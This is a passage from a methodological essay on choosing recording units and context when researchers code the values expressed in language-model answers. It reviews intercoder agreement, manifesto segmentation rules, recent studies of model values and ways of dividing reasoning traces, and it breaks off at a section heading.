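They solved this by having the lead researcher set all the units, because he knew far more about the subject. He coded a transcript, putting a bracket beside each passage, and then removed the codes but left the brackets. His assistant, an undergraduate, coded the same bracketed passages.

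Agreement improved over several rounds, in which the two coders also discussed and revised the codes, but levelled off at 54 per cent for all 60 codes and 65 per cent for the nine broad, primary codes. They calculated these figures by dividing the number of times both coders gave a passage the same code by the number of times at least one of them did. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 96 per cent for all codes and 97 per cent for the primary codes.

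These figures aren't corrected for chance. Campbell and colleagues decided against Krippendorff's alpha partly because they mistakenly thought it assumes that all codes are equally likely. Alpha's expected disagreement is based on how often the coders used each code. A better reason was that most passages received several codes, which some agreement measures can't handle. With so many codes, chance agreement was probably low anyway.

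Passages that need several codes are too large by Geisler and Swarts's standard. But Campbell and colleagues wanted to find and reread everything people had said on a theme, not to count units for statistics, so some extra background in a passage does no harm. Extra background would be a problem for someone reporting how often safety took priority over autonomy.

#### How brackets can inflate agreement

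The second coder learns from a bracket that the passage contains something worth coding, and which sentences belong together according to someone who already had a code in mind. If the lead researcher brackets segments 9 and 10 of the answer about the father, for example, the second coder no longer has to notice that the eye test and the doctor form one piece of advice. The second coder also has no chance to code a passage that the lead researcher overlooks, so the omission never appears as a disagreement.

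Suppose two coders working from unmarked answers identify ten distinct passages between them. Both mark six of these, and they give the same code to five of the six. They agree on the code for 83 per cent of the shared passages, but they agree on both the boundaries and the code for only half of the ten. A study that gives coders passages already marked can't measure the second figure.

Campbell and colleagues raise the possibility of inflation themselves, but they doubted that it affected their results much because their coders had mostly disagreed about how much text to include rather than which code to use. They suggest having the same two people code a transcript twice, once with brackets around only the most relevant words and once with the background included. Similar agreement in both versions would ease the concern, but it wouldn't show that another researcher would bracket the same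 passages. They also suggest that two lead researchers divide a transcript separately and compare the results. This second test is more important for units of meaning because it checks whether researchers choose the same passages.

#### Why negotiated agreement isn't reliability

The rise in agreement from 54 to 96 per cent measures how well two coders could settle their differences. They resolved 91 per cent of their disagreements, and 91 per cent of the initial 46 points of disagreement is about 42 points, which accounts for the whole rise. Campbell and colleagues distinguish this negotiated agreement from "reliability", a term they use only for coders who work in isolation.

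When the two resolved a disagreement, the assistant gave way 69 per cent of the time and the lead researcher 31 per cent. This may reflect the lead researcher's greater knowledge, but he was also the assistant's employer, so the assistant may have felt pressure to agree. Campbell and colleagues discussed this risk with the assistant and concluded that it wasn't serious, noting that the assistant refused to give way on some points. They also report that the lead researcher's original codes were correct 87 per cent of the time and the assistant's 75 per cent, where "correct" means matching the negotiated result, which the lead researcher had helped to decide.

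The negotiation probably improved the codes, because a knowledgeable person can explain a remark that a newcomer has misread. But no other expert coded the transcripts, so the study did not test whether another expert would reach the same codes. The 54 per cent figure is therefore the better guide to reproducibility, though only for coders who receive the brackets. A study of model answers can use negotiation to improve its manual, but it should then test the manual on new answers with coders who took no part in the discussion.

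### High agreement with different results

Coders can agree closely whichever unit they use and still produce results that differ between units, as a study of video recordings shows. In *How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion*, Ceccaldi, Lehmann-Willenbrock and colleagues (2019) studied how united small groups appeared to observers. They chose 12 recordings, each just under a minute long, of a game in which some players propose how to split a sum of money and everyone loses it if they can't agree in time.

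Ceccaldi and colleagues divided the recordings in several ways. Some units were fixed intervals of 8, 15 or 21 seconds. Others were "thought units", which ended at changes such as a new speaker or a new main argument, and lasted 8 seconds on average. For the "event units", a psychologist looked for changes in features such as the players' goals, movements and interactions, and started a new unit after three kinds of change, counting a change of goal as two. Event units lasted 21 seconds on average. Ninety-nine volunteers then rated units for task cohesion, such as whether players shared a goal, and social cohesion, such as whether they seemed in tune with each other.

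Agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every method, where 1 is perfect. These figures are for the average of about seven ratings per unit, which is steadier than one person's rating. A figure of 0.96 for the average corresponds to roughly 0.77 for a single rater, so a project with only two coders shouldn't expect agreement this high.

The spread of scores differed by method. For task cohesion, the standard deviation was 1.28 with thought units, 1.72 with event units and 2.49 with 21-second intervals. For social cohesion the order was reversed, with 2.15 for thought units, 1.89 for event units and 1.61 for intervals. Ceccaldi and colleagues prefer event units because they captured variation fairly well on both dimensions, but a wider spread doesn't prove that scores are more accurate.

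Ceccaldi and colleagues' comparison with an expert who watched each recording whole is more informative. For social cohesion, the average squared difference from the expert's score was 25.4 with thought units, 13.8 with event units and 6.9 with 21-second intervals. Only the difference between thought units and 21-second intervals was statistically significant, and for task cohesion none of the differences were. So short units of meaning can give a worse picture of the whole than longer fixed ones. The reason could be their length or where their boundaries fell, but we can't tell which from these results because the comparison left out the 8-second intervals.

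The study involved one game, one expert and no written text, so its figures don't apply to model answers. But it gives researchers good reason not to choose a unit just because coders agree on it. Two coders could give every sentence about the father the same code and still miss that the model would respect his secrecy if he took the test.

### Letting a program divide the text

A program can also look for units of meaning. In *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured text*, Nikolaev and Papay (2025) trained models on the Manifesto Project's hand-coded statements. Their main model predicts where each statement in a manifesto starts and which category it belongs to. They tested it on 41 countries, each time leaving the test country out of the training data.

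Nikolaev and Papay measured success with an F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the human coders' statements and adds few of its own. A statement counted as a match only if its boundaries and category were both the same as the human coders'. The score was 40.7 out of 100 when the model set the boundaries and 48.6 when they supplied the human ones. Boundaries therefore caused some of the errors, but the model often chose a different category even with the human boundaries.

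These errors had little effect on party positions. Left-right scores based on the model's labels had a correlation of 0.74 with scores based on the human labels, and using the human boundaries raised this only to 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that received 30 worked examples but no further training, had the lowest F1 scores in a test on four countries, between about 23 and 33. It nevertheless produced the best left-right scores for Bulgaria, with a correlation of 0.62.

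This supports the assumption behind Däubler and colleagues' proposal that totals for long texts can be accurate despite many errors in individual units. It also shows that an accurate total is not evidence that the individual units were coded correctly. A model coder (a language model that applies a coding manual) could accurately report how often 300 answers favour safety while misreading many of them.

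The low F1 scores also need some caution because human coders don't reproduce each other's quasi-sentences, so the model sometimes loses marks for a division that another person might have made. Llama 3.1 8B also dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how well newer, larger models can divide text. Human codes aren't always the best standard for totals either. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* that language model estimates of policy in coalition declarations fit standard models of government formation better than hand-coded estimates do.

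### When each kind of unit is defensible

Researchers should choose the simplest unit that can support the claim they want to make. A fixed unit can be as large as a whole answer, and coders can't disagree about where an answer ends.

| Claim | Defensible unit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| How much text a model gives to each value | Sentence or bullet, with its length in words | Few units contain both values |
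| How often a set of answers gives a value as a reason | Sentence or bullet | Dividing a sample of the answers differently gives nearly the same totals |
| Which value prevails in an answer | Whole answer | The answer deals with one conflict, and the codes allow for a conditional result |
| How a model resolves each of several conflicts in one answer | Unit of meaning that includes the advice and any conditions on it | Coders who work separately mark nearly the same passages |

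If the researcher wants to know which value prevails, the best unit for the original answer about the father is the whole answer. It deals with one conflict, and a code such as "safety, but only if he refuses the test" would record the result without making the coder choose between the two values. If the model had also advised against hiding the car keys, dividing the answer into units of meaning would be worth the extra work, because each decision would need its own code.

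If coders can't agree on where passages begin and end, the researcher should revise the boundary rules and test them on new answers, or go back to a fixed unit and make a narrower claim. Passages that only one person has bracketed are still useful for finding material to reread, or for testing the codes separately from the boundaries. A researcher who uses them to test the codes should report that the agreement applies only to coders who receive the same brackets.

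## The units that studies of model values have used

Researchers who study the values in language model answers have used recording units as large as a whole conversation and as small as a single argument. Most use language models to code the text because they want to cover far more of it than people could read.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) listed the values that the chatbot Claude expressed over whole conversations. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) scored single answers on two competing values. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger et al., 2026) measured values at each turn of a conversation. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) divided answers into arguments and coded those. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao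 et al., 2025) avoided coding free text by having models choose from eight set phrases.

| Study | Recording unit | Source of the values or scores | Check | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The model's side of a conversation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes short labels | People reviewed 80 conversations, with no test of agreement between reviewers | Which values appear with which tasks | Which value gave way |
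| Zhang and colleagues | A whole answer | A model coder matches it to a scale from 0 to 6 for each value | No human check reported for the value scores | How strongly an answer favours each value | Which passage or condition decided the score |
| Liscio and colleagues | One turn, with the conversation so far as context | A formula estimates values from a model's internal activity | Tested on labelled texts, but not against human judgements of the conversations | How the balance between two values shifts | Which of the two values moved |
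| Nair and Wang | One argument | GPT-4o extracts arguments and picks values from a list of 301 | Inspection of samples | Which values come first when models must rank them | Priority in answers written without that instruction |
| Murthy and colleagues | One choice from eight phrases | A statistical model infers weights from the choices | Tested on choices left out of the fitting | How a model balances informing and pleasing in a set task | How it handles a conflict in its own words |

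### What a list of values leaves out

Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the model had to make subjective judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values on the model's side of each conversation, in labels of one to four words. It had to include values that the model only implied, for instance by redirecting a request. This produced 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation.

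In one of their worked examples, a user wants proof that Islam forbids foreign exchange trading. The model twice declines to give a ruling and recommends asking a scholar. The labels for the model's side are "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". A separate list for the user contains "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence". Neither list records that the user and the model were at odds, though a reader can guess it from the two lists.

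Huang and colleagues also coded how the model responded to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance. This comes closer to coding value conflicts, but it covers only those between the user and the model, not those within the model's own answer, such as autonomy against safety in the answer about the father who still drives. As with counts of value mentions, reversing that answer's advice would probably leave the list of values unchanged.

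Such lists are more useful for comparing large sets of conversations. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Finding these patterns requires only a record of which values appeared.

The list of values also depends on what the coder is told to look for. Huang and colleagues ran a second version of their instructions that covered only values the model stated outright. For a conversation in which the model shortened product titles, the main version gave helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, while the second gave none. The recording unit was the same both times, but the main version counted latent values and the second counted only manifest ones.

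A whole conversation can also mix the model's own advice with text it writes for the user. If a user asks for a prayer, it is debatable whether "religious devotion" is the model's value. Huang and colleagues' definition includes it because devotion guides what the model writes, though they acknowledge that willingness to write something isn't the same as endorsing it. Smaller units would let a researcher code the prayer separately from the model's comments on it.

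Zhang and colleagues used a similar list for part of their study. Claude 4 Opus identified the values that set each of twelve models' answers apart from the others, and the researchers sorted these values into 26 categories and counted them. "Ethical responsibility" appeared more often in the answers of Claude models, and efficiency in those of OpenAI's models. The researchers call this "value prioritization", but their counts, like other counts of values, are better evidence of which values a model's answers emphasise than of which they would give up.

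### Scores for two competing values

Zhang and colleagues' main measure deals with trade-offs more directly. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values from Huang and colleagues' list and had models write user questions that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also made versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one value. This gave more than 410,000 questions for the twelve models to answer.

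For each question, Claude 4 Opus wrote two scales, one per value. Each scale described seven ways of answering, from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme favour (6). A model coder then matched the answers to these descriptions. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because models often give inconsistent results when asked directly for a number.

Because the scales are separate, an answer can score high on both. Suppose the answer about the father gets 4 for autonomy and 4 for safety. An answer that praised both values but gave no advice might get the same scores, although it doesn't resolve the trade-off. The scores also don't record the condition "if he refuses".

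The context unit was unusually large because the model coder received the answers of all twelve models together. A mildly cautious answer might therefore score differently beside eleven refusals than beside eleven reckless answers. Researchers could test this by having the coder score some answers one at a time.

The study's purpose, however, was to compare models. Zhang and colleagues looked for questions on which models disagree, since these may reveal gaps or contradictions in the rules developers write for them. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each of the two values and used the larger one. A standard deviation of at least 1.5 means that at least two models were three or more points apart. More than 70,000 questions produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Some of this disagreement could come from the coder, because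 random scoring errors also increase the standard deviation.

Liscio and colleagues combined two values into a single number for each turn. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates values from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The measure is:

relative alignment = standardised score for value A − standardised score for value B

The probe uses the activations at the end of a turn, after the model has processed the whole conversation so far. This leaves no marked passage for a second coder to check.

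Liscio and colleagues had one model act as the assistant and another as the user for ten turns. The scenarios set self-direction against security, or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. The researchers steered the assistant towards one value while the user pushed for the same value or the opposing one. When the user pushed for the opposing value, the value that the assistant favoured without steering prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases.

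These averages sometimes hid large changes between turns. In one condition, the researchers told Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. The model's relative alignment with self-direction was 2.10 in the first turn but only about 0.1 to 0.4 in later turns. A code for the whole conversation would show that self-direction prevailed, but the first turn accounts for more than a third of the average. Researchers who want to know whether advice changes under pressure therefore need a unit no larger than a turn.

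Subtracting one score from the other also hides which of the two changed. Suppose a model first tells the user to respect the father's independence, and in the next turn adds that he could injure other people. The balance moves towards safety, although the model hasn't taken back what it said about independence. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't show whether one value rose, the other fell, or both changed. Zhang and colleagues' separate scores would show this.

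### Using the order of arguments as a ranking

Nair and Wang tested whether models show the same value preferences in short choices as in long answers. They used five families of models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each before and after alignment (further training to follow instructions and match human preferences). The models dated from around 2024 and all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that people use now.

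The short choices came from DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma has two possible actions, and the dataset lists the values behind each one. The model answers only "Action 1" or "Action 2". Nair and Wang estimated its preference for each value with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games. They treated the values behind each action as a team, which wins when the model chooses that action.

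For the long answers, the models had to give exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments on the same dilemmas and on 63 public-issue questions from another dataset, OpinionQA. GPT-4o extracted the arguments, with instructions to disregard the answer's overall stance. It then chose values for each argument from the 301 in DailyDilemmas. Its instructions were to choose five values per argument, although the example in the paper has four.

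Nair and Wang represent a model's preferences as a list of weights, one for each value. They take this representation from Ye, Xie and colleagues' work on "generative psychometrics", which uses language models to measure human and AI values. For long answers, the weight is:

preference for a value = − average of (position of the first argument with that value / number of arguments)

The average covers only answers in which the value appears. The minus sign gives higher scores to values that come earlier.

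If GPT-4o extracted the five bullets from the answer about the father as its arguments, autonomy would first appear in argument 1 of 5 and score −0.2, while safety would first appear in argument 4 and score −0.8. This measure would show a clear preference for autonomy, even though the answer advises telling the doctor if the father refuses an eye test. GPT-4o might omit that advice because it has to disregard the answer's stance.

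#### Why position can stand for priority

The example also doesn't meet a condition of the method. Nair and Wang told the models to order their arguments by their own value preferences, starting with arguments for the action they agreed with. Because this instruction in effect gave the models a ranking task, position can stand for priority. Without it, an answer might start with the father's independence for other reasons, such as acknowledging an objection before answering it. Researchers therefore can't treat this score as a ranking of values when they apply it to ordinary answers.

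The score depends on how well the model follows the instruction, and models that haven't yet had alignment training may follow such instructions poorly. If consistency improves after alignment, the cause could be better compliance, more stable preferences, or both.

#### What the correlations show

Preferences from short choices correlated only weakly with those from long answers, whether the models gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments. Alignment modestly improved the correlations overall. Among the long answers, preferences from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched those from 5 arguments, particularly for everyday dilemmas. The correlations were generally lower for OpinionQA, where alignment didn't improve them consistently.

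Nair and Wang conclude that short tests are a poor guide to the values in long answers. Their results support caution, but the short and long tests differ in more than length. The study codes short choices by whole dilemma, using value labels from the dataset, and long answers by argument, using value labels from GPT-4o. The scoring methods also differ.

With TrueSkill, how much a choice changes the values' scores depends partly on how many values each action is labeled with. TrueSkill adds up the scores of the values behind each action, so it initially predicts that the action with more values will win. In Nair and Wang's example, every value starts at 25. A model first chooses an action with five values over one with two, which raises each winning value by only 0.013. It then chooses an action with three values over one with four, which raises honesty from 25.013 to 29.465.

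Comparing long answers with each other avoids these differences, but the number of arguments can still affect the ranking. Suppose a model's five-argument answers are the first halves of its ten-argument answers. In the ten-argument answers, loyalty is always the fourth argument, while privacy is second in half of them and eighth in the rest. Every ten-argument answer then includes both values, while all of the five-argument answers include loyalty but only half include privacy.

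| Arguments per answer | Privacy: average position | Loyalty: average position | Higher preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5 | 0.4 | Loyalty |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Privacy |

The shorter answers end before privacy's late appearances, so those no longer count towards its average. The ranking reverses even though the model presents its arguments in the same order. This could explain some of the inconsistency between lengths.

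Nair and Wang also sampled ten long answers at the same length and compared the preferences they implied. This is a useful baseline because a model whose rankings vary when it repeats the same task will also look inconsistent across lengths. The OLMo model was inconsistent in this test, so its weak correlation between short and long answers is poor evidence that length changed its preferences.

#### Conflicts inside one argument

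An argument for a value can itself contain a trade-off. Nair and Wang examined a Qwen model's arguments for values it had ranked low. In the model's short choices, avoiding conflict scored 20.28, below respect at 32.31 and trust at 29.05. Its argument for avoiding conflict included the caveat that a less confrontational approach could erode respect and trust.

GPT-4o only had to list the values that support an argument, so its codes can't show that one value counts against another. Values from the same argument also share a position, so the score can't rank them against each other. Smaller units, such as the single factual claims that researchers may use to check facts, wouldn't solve this because they would separate the case for avoiding conflict from the objection to it.

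### Choices with known alternatives

A coder who reads a free answer has to infer what else the model could have written in order to judge what it gave up. Murthy and colleagues listed the alternatives. In one scenario, someone asks an expert how their cake tasted, and the model is given the expert's true opinion on a scale from one to five stars. The model then chooses what the expert would say from four descriptions and their negations. Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" is kinder than the truth but less informative.

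Murthy and colleagues used a model of polite speech from research on people. It assumes that a speaker weighs three goals:

value of a phrase = (w₁ × informativeness) + (w₂ × social value) + (w₃ × self-presentation)

Social value is how favorable the phrase makes the speaker's opinion seem to the listener. Self-presentation is how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A speaker is more likely to choose phrases with a higher total value. Murthy and colleagues counted each language model's choices and inferred the weights that best explain them.

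Models with extra reasoning steps gave more weight to information than to social value. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected directions, but more sharply than for people. The inferred weights predicted choices that Murthy and colleagues had set aside, with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights.

A researcher could adapt this method by offering models a fixed set of recommendations about the father, from "tell the doctor now" to "respect his decision". Coders would no longer have to decide where the advice begins or which value it favours. But the study would measure how models choose between recommendations. Nair and Wang's results are a reason to test whether those choices match the advice models give in long answers.

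### How far the researchers checked the codes

The highest figure comes from Huang and colleagues, whose six reviewers divided up 80 conversations and accepted the extracted values in 98.8 per cent of them. Each reviewer first thought of the values they would have chosen, then judged whether the model coder's list covered those values and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little.

This check shows that the lists were plausible, but not that different coders would produce the same ones. One reviewer might accept "autonomy, safety, empathy" for the answer about the father, and another might accept "privacy, public responsibility, family loyalty". Seeing the list in advance also makes it easier for reviewers to agree with it, much as Campbell and colleagues' brackets made agreement easier for their second coder. Huang and colleagues didn't test agreement between reviewers and describe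 this as a limitation.

The reviewers accepted the code for how the model responded to the user's values less often, in 90 per cent of cases. They had the most trouble with conversations that contained subtle or mixed signals about values. Studies of trade-offs will include many such conversations, so the 98.8 per cent figure is probably too high for them.

Nair and Wang checked samples of GPT-4o's work and found it generally accurate, but they give no agreement figure. GPT-4o both divided the answers into arguments and chose the values. A mistake in dividing an answer could change the position of every later argument, and checking only the value labels might not reveal it.

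Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Pairs of models agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.42. These figures aren't evidence about the reliability of the value scores, because judging compliance is a different task.

A fixed unit doesn't guarantee agreement on codes. For example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer provided one. The model o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions. Both models assessed the same complete answer but interpreted the rule on factual accuracy differently.

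Liscio and colleagues tested their probe on texts that already had value labels. Its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the labels, which they consider reasonable for such a subjective task. However, they tested it on standalone texts and then used it on conversations in the experiment, without comparing its results for those conversations with human judgements. Subtracting one imperfect score from another can also combine their errors, so small shifts between turns need particular caution.

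## Dividing a structured answer and deciding how much the coder may read

Giving coders written rules makes errors in dividing an answer, such as those GPT-4o may have made for Nair and Wang, rarer and easier to spot. The rules for party manifestos cover headings and bullets, but a model answer may also contain nested lists, comparison tables, conditional advice and a closing summary. Coders also need to know how much of the surrounding text they may read.

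### Rules for dividing the answer

In one workable procedure, a program first cuts the answer into small numbered segments, at each list item and at the punctuation marks that Benoit and colleagues treated as sentence endings. Coders then join the segments that belong together and record only their numbers, for example "9–10". They never have to decide where a bullet ends, and anyone can see which segments they joined.

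*Calpric* (2020) gives a reason for dividing texts before anyone codes them. Paid online workers labelled three privacy policies as full documents, as paragraphs or as short segments extracted by a program. Full documents took 4.3 times as long as segments, and workers agreed less on them because they often marked different stretches of text. They also tended to pick easy passages that a keyword search would find. Coders looking for trade-offs in an undivided answer could similarly mark only those signalled by words like "however" and miss the rest. The test covered only three documents, but the results fit what Campbell and colleagues found when they let coders mark interview passages freely.

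The table gives rules for model answers. Some come from manifesto coding, and the others are proposals for handling features that manifestos rarely have.

| Part of the answer | Rule | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Not a unit, but coders see it with everything beneath it. A heading that makes a claim ("Safety comes first") is a unit | Program finds headings; coder spots claims |
| Line that introduces a list | Not a unit, but coders see it with every item | Program |
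| Bullet or sentence fragment | One unit, even without a verb or a full stop | Program |
| Nested bullets | Each lowest-level bullet is a unit, with the bullets above it in view. A higher bullet is also a unit if it makes a claim | Program finds levels; coder spots claims |
| Table | One unit for each option, with the row and column labels in view | Program separates cells; coder identifies options |
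| Conditional advice | Keep the action with its condition, even across sentences or bullets | Coder |
| Sentence with two separate decisions | Split it | Coder |
| Summary | Mark it as a repeat and leave it out of counts, unless it changes the advice | Coder |
| Caveat | A separate unit, unless it says when to act differently. Then join it to the advice | Coder |
| Courtesy or linking sentence | A unit with no value code | Coder |

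In *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, the handbook of the Comparative Manifesto Project, Volkens (2002) tells coders not to code section headings but to consult them when two categories seem to fit a statement. The same rule suits the answer about the father who still drives. "Your father's independence" introduces the three bullets below it, so counting the heading would give autonomy four reasons when the answer contains three. Benoit and colleagues also ignored headlines, except where the original coder had clearly treated one as a quasi-sentence.

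*Lists.* Layout can change the number of units without changing the content. In an example from Volkens, a party announces new foreign policy initiatives and lists six. Her coders find seven quasi-sentences whether the party uses bullets or running text. Under the punctuation rules of Benoit and colleagues, the bulleted version has seven units and the running text has two. A researcher who used those rules to compare a model that often uses bullets with one that writes paragraphs would partly be measuring formatting.

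One remedy is to split lists inside sentences as well. In *Analyzing Manifestos in their Electoral Context*, Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues do this for Austrian manifestos, dividing one sentence about the economy, welfare, learning, education, food and the environment into six statements. But their rule would also split "shop and see friends" in segment 5, and probably segments 3 and 7. Autonomy would then lead safety by five reasons to three instead of three to two. The finer division is worth the effort when a study compares models that lay out their answers differently, provided coders apply it to both bullets and prose.

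When a line introduces a bulleted list, Benoit and colleagues add its words to the first bullet only, which is enough for counting words. But if a model writes "Tell the doctor if:" above three bullets, this method would separate the second and third bullets from the advice they belong to. In this case, the rule for conditional advice overrides the rule for bullets, and the whole list becomes one unit.

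*Tables.* The manifesto handbook is little help with tables, because it excludes statistics and tables of contents from coding. In a table with the rows "Tell the doctor now" and "Ask him to take a test first", and the columns "His independence" and "Road safety", a cell that contains only "Low" means nothing alone. Each row should be a unit, because it shows what one option does for each value and so can contain a trade-off. If the model puts the options in the columns instead, each column should be a unit.

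*Conditional advice.* Advice and its condition should stay together, as they do in a t-unit. Volkens, by contrast, splits "Because we want freedom, we need strong military forces" in two because it states two political goals. Coders also have to look across sentences to keep segment 10 with the eye test in segment 9. A program can flag words such as "unless" and "otherwise", but finding what the condition refers to takes judgement.

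A closing summary that only repeats the answer's advice, such as "In short, suggest an eye test first, and tell the doctor if he refuses", shouldn't be counted a second time. "In short, tell the doctor" leaves out the condition that he first refuses the test, so it is new advice and possibly a contradiction. Researchers who measure emphasis rather than priority may want to count repeats, but they should report them separately.

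A caveat belongs with the advice if it tells the user when to do something else. Segment 11 says only that laws on unfit drivers differ, so it remains a separate unit. "Check the law first, and don't contact the doctor if it forbids you" would belong with the advice. This test agrees with an instruction from Volkens to code what a statement says, not what the coder thinks it may lead to. Coders who apply the test will treat segment 11 the same way, but it can't show whether users take the caveat as a real qualification.

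Volkens gives a linking sentence the same code as the sentences around it. In her example about farmers, "To this end, we envisage several measures" counts as a third statement on agriculture. If a model introduced every list with a stock phrase, this rule would add an extra unit each time for whichever value came next. Coders can avoid this by giving linking sentences no value code.

For the answer about the father, the program produces ten segments once it sets the two headings aside. The coder joins segments 9 and 10, which leaves nine units.

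| Units | Type | Value code |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | Reasons | Autonomy |
| 7 and 8 | Reasons | Safety |
| 9–10 | Conditional advice | Safety, but only if he refuses the test |
| 11 | Caveat | None |
| 1 and 12 | Courtesy | None |

### Why a reasoning trace is a separate text

Some models display a reasoning trace, the text in which they work through a problem before answering. Researchers should give the trace its own units and totals, because it may contain options that the model drops before advising the user. According to the prompt that *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses to divide traces, models often state an answer in the trace and then keep checking it. A coder who treats the first recommendation in a trace as the result could therefore record advice that the model later abandons.

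Repetition is another reason to count the trace and the answer separately. For *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), annotators coded the steps in traces by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They judged 48.8 per cent of the steps repetitive and another 24.1 per cent irrelevant. Traces about personal advice may differ, but units from a long, repetitive trace could easily outnumber the nine in the father's answer if a researcher pooled the counts. Separate totals are also more useful because they let the researcher compare the value that gets most attention in the trace with the one that the answer puts first.

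Agreement on one kind of text is also weak evidence of agreement on another. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) had annotators label the reasoning in 34 responses from each of two versions of a Qwen model. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects agreement for chance, was 0.29 for the version trained to produce long reasoning and 0.15 for the ordinary one. When annotators relabelled the responses under another scheme, kappa rose to 0.48 for the long-reasoning version but only to 0.19 for the ordinary one.

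Recent studies divide traces in several ways, mostly by mechanical rules:

- *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cuts at blank lines. It describes this as a common default, but notes that few studies have validated any way of dividing traces.
- *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) treats every non-empty line as a segment in 6,000 traces, and records where each segment starts and ends.
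- *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) codes single sentences by the stage of problem solving they belong to.
- *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) uses sentences or clauses. Half of its segments are no longer than 16 tokens (words or parts of words).

A language model can also do the dividing. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) advises against this because a model may divide the same trace differently on each attempt and may alter the wording, and instead cuts where a sentence end is followed by a blank line. The *Apriel-Reasoner* prompt addresses altered wording by requiring that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly. A program can check this quickly, and researchers should run the same check on divided answers. It will catch missing or altered text, but not a badly placed boundary.

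Traces of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, are easier to divide because software has already logged each step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) turns these logs into an ordered, nested list. On one set of traces, its program reproduced all 235 units that researchers had made by hand. Two models that labelled the same traces agreed 91 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

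Most of this work on dividing written reasoning concerns mathematics, where a new calculation often marks a new step. A trace about the father would have no such markers. Blank lines are a reasonable first way to divide it, but a researcher would have to check by hand whether they separate one consideration from the next.

### How context changes the meaning of a segment

After fixing the units, the researcher has to decide what else coders may read. Segment 8 of the father's answer, "Other road users never agreed to that risk", becomes clearer with each addition to the context.

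| What the coder reads | What the coder can tell about segment 8 |
|---|---|
| The segment alone | Some road users face a risk without their consent. The risk could come from a driver, a new road layout or a self-driving car |
| Its list and heading | The risk is a crash caused by poor sight, and the segment is a reason to protect safety |
| The whole answer | The reason competes with the father's independence, and the model acts on it only if he refuses an eye test |
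| The answer with the user and system prompts | The user asked whether to break a confidence. The coder can also see whether the model had instructions to stress safety |

A careful coder who reads only segment 8 might record no value. Dolezal and colleagues separate bare reports of fact from a party's positions. In their example, a sentence says that more than 400,000 Austrians care for relatives or close acquaintances at home, but doesn't reveal whether the party approves. Segment 8 looks much like such a report when read out of context. The heading and the bullet above it are enough to identify it as a reason for safety.

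The whole answer also shows what the model did with the reason. A coder needs this to judge whether safety prevailed, but not to identify which value segment 8 supports.

*Segmenting the Data* warns against analysing a person's interview responses without considering how the interviewer's questions shaped them. The user's question matters for the same reason. If the user had asked only "What are the dangers of driving with poor sight?", a list of dangers would be little evidence of the model's priorities.

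A system prompt contains standing instructions from the company or developer that runs the chatbot. If one of them is "always mention the danger to other drivers", segment 8 still gives a reason for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the model would give that reason without being told to. The system prompt matters more for interpreting the code than for assigning it.

### The risk of reading the conclusion back

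More context can also distort codes. A coder who knows that the answer ends with "tell the doctor" may treat the bullets on independence as polite concessions and give them no value code. The same coder may read segment 9 as a first step towards reporting the father, although on its own it could equally be a way of respecting him. The researcher would think that each of the nine units had provided separate evidence, but the ending would have influenced most of the codes. Agreement between coders might even rise, because they would all have read the same ending.

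Volkens takes a middle course by having coders read the whole paragraph before they code its first statement, with special attention to the sentences that follow an unclear one. They then code only what the statement itself says. This lets them use nearby text to resolve an ambiguity without guessing where the argument is going.

Letting each coder decide how much context to read doesn't solve the problem. Two coders may then disagree about segment 8 simply because they read different amounts. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) describes annotators who traced references and links between parts of a text, some of whom checked their interpretation against a broad stretch of preceding text while others relied on their immediate reading. Researchers also can't assume that coders are content with very little context. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a survey of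 online annotators in which more than half wanted more context for confusing tasks.

### What experiments with different contexts have found

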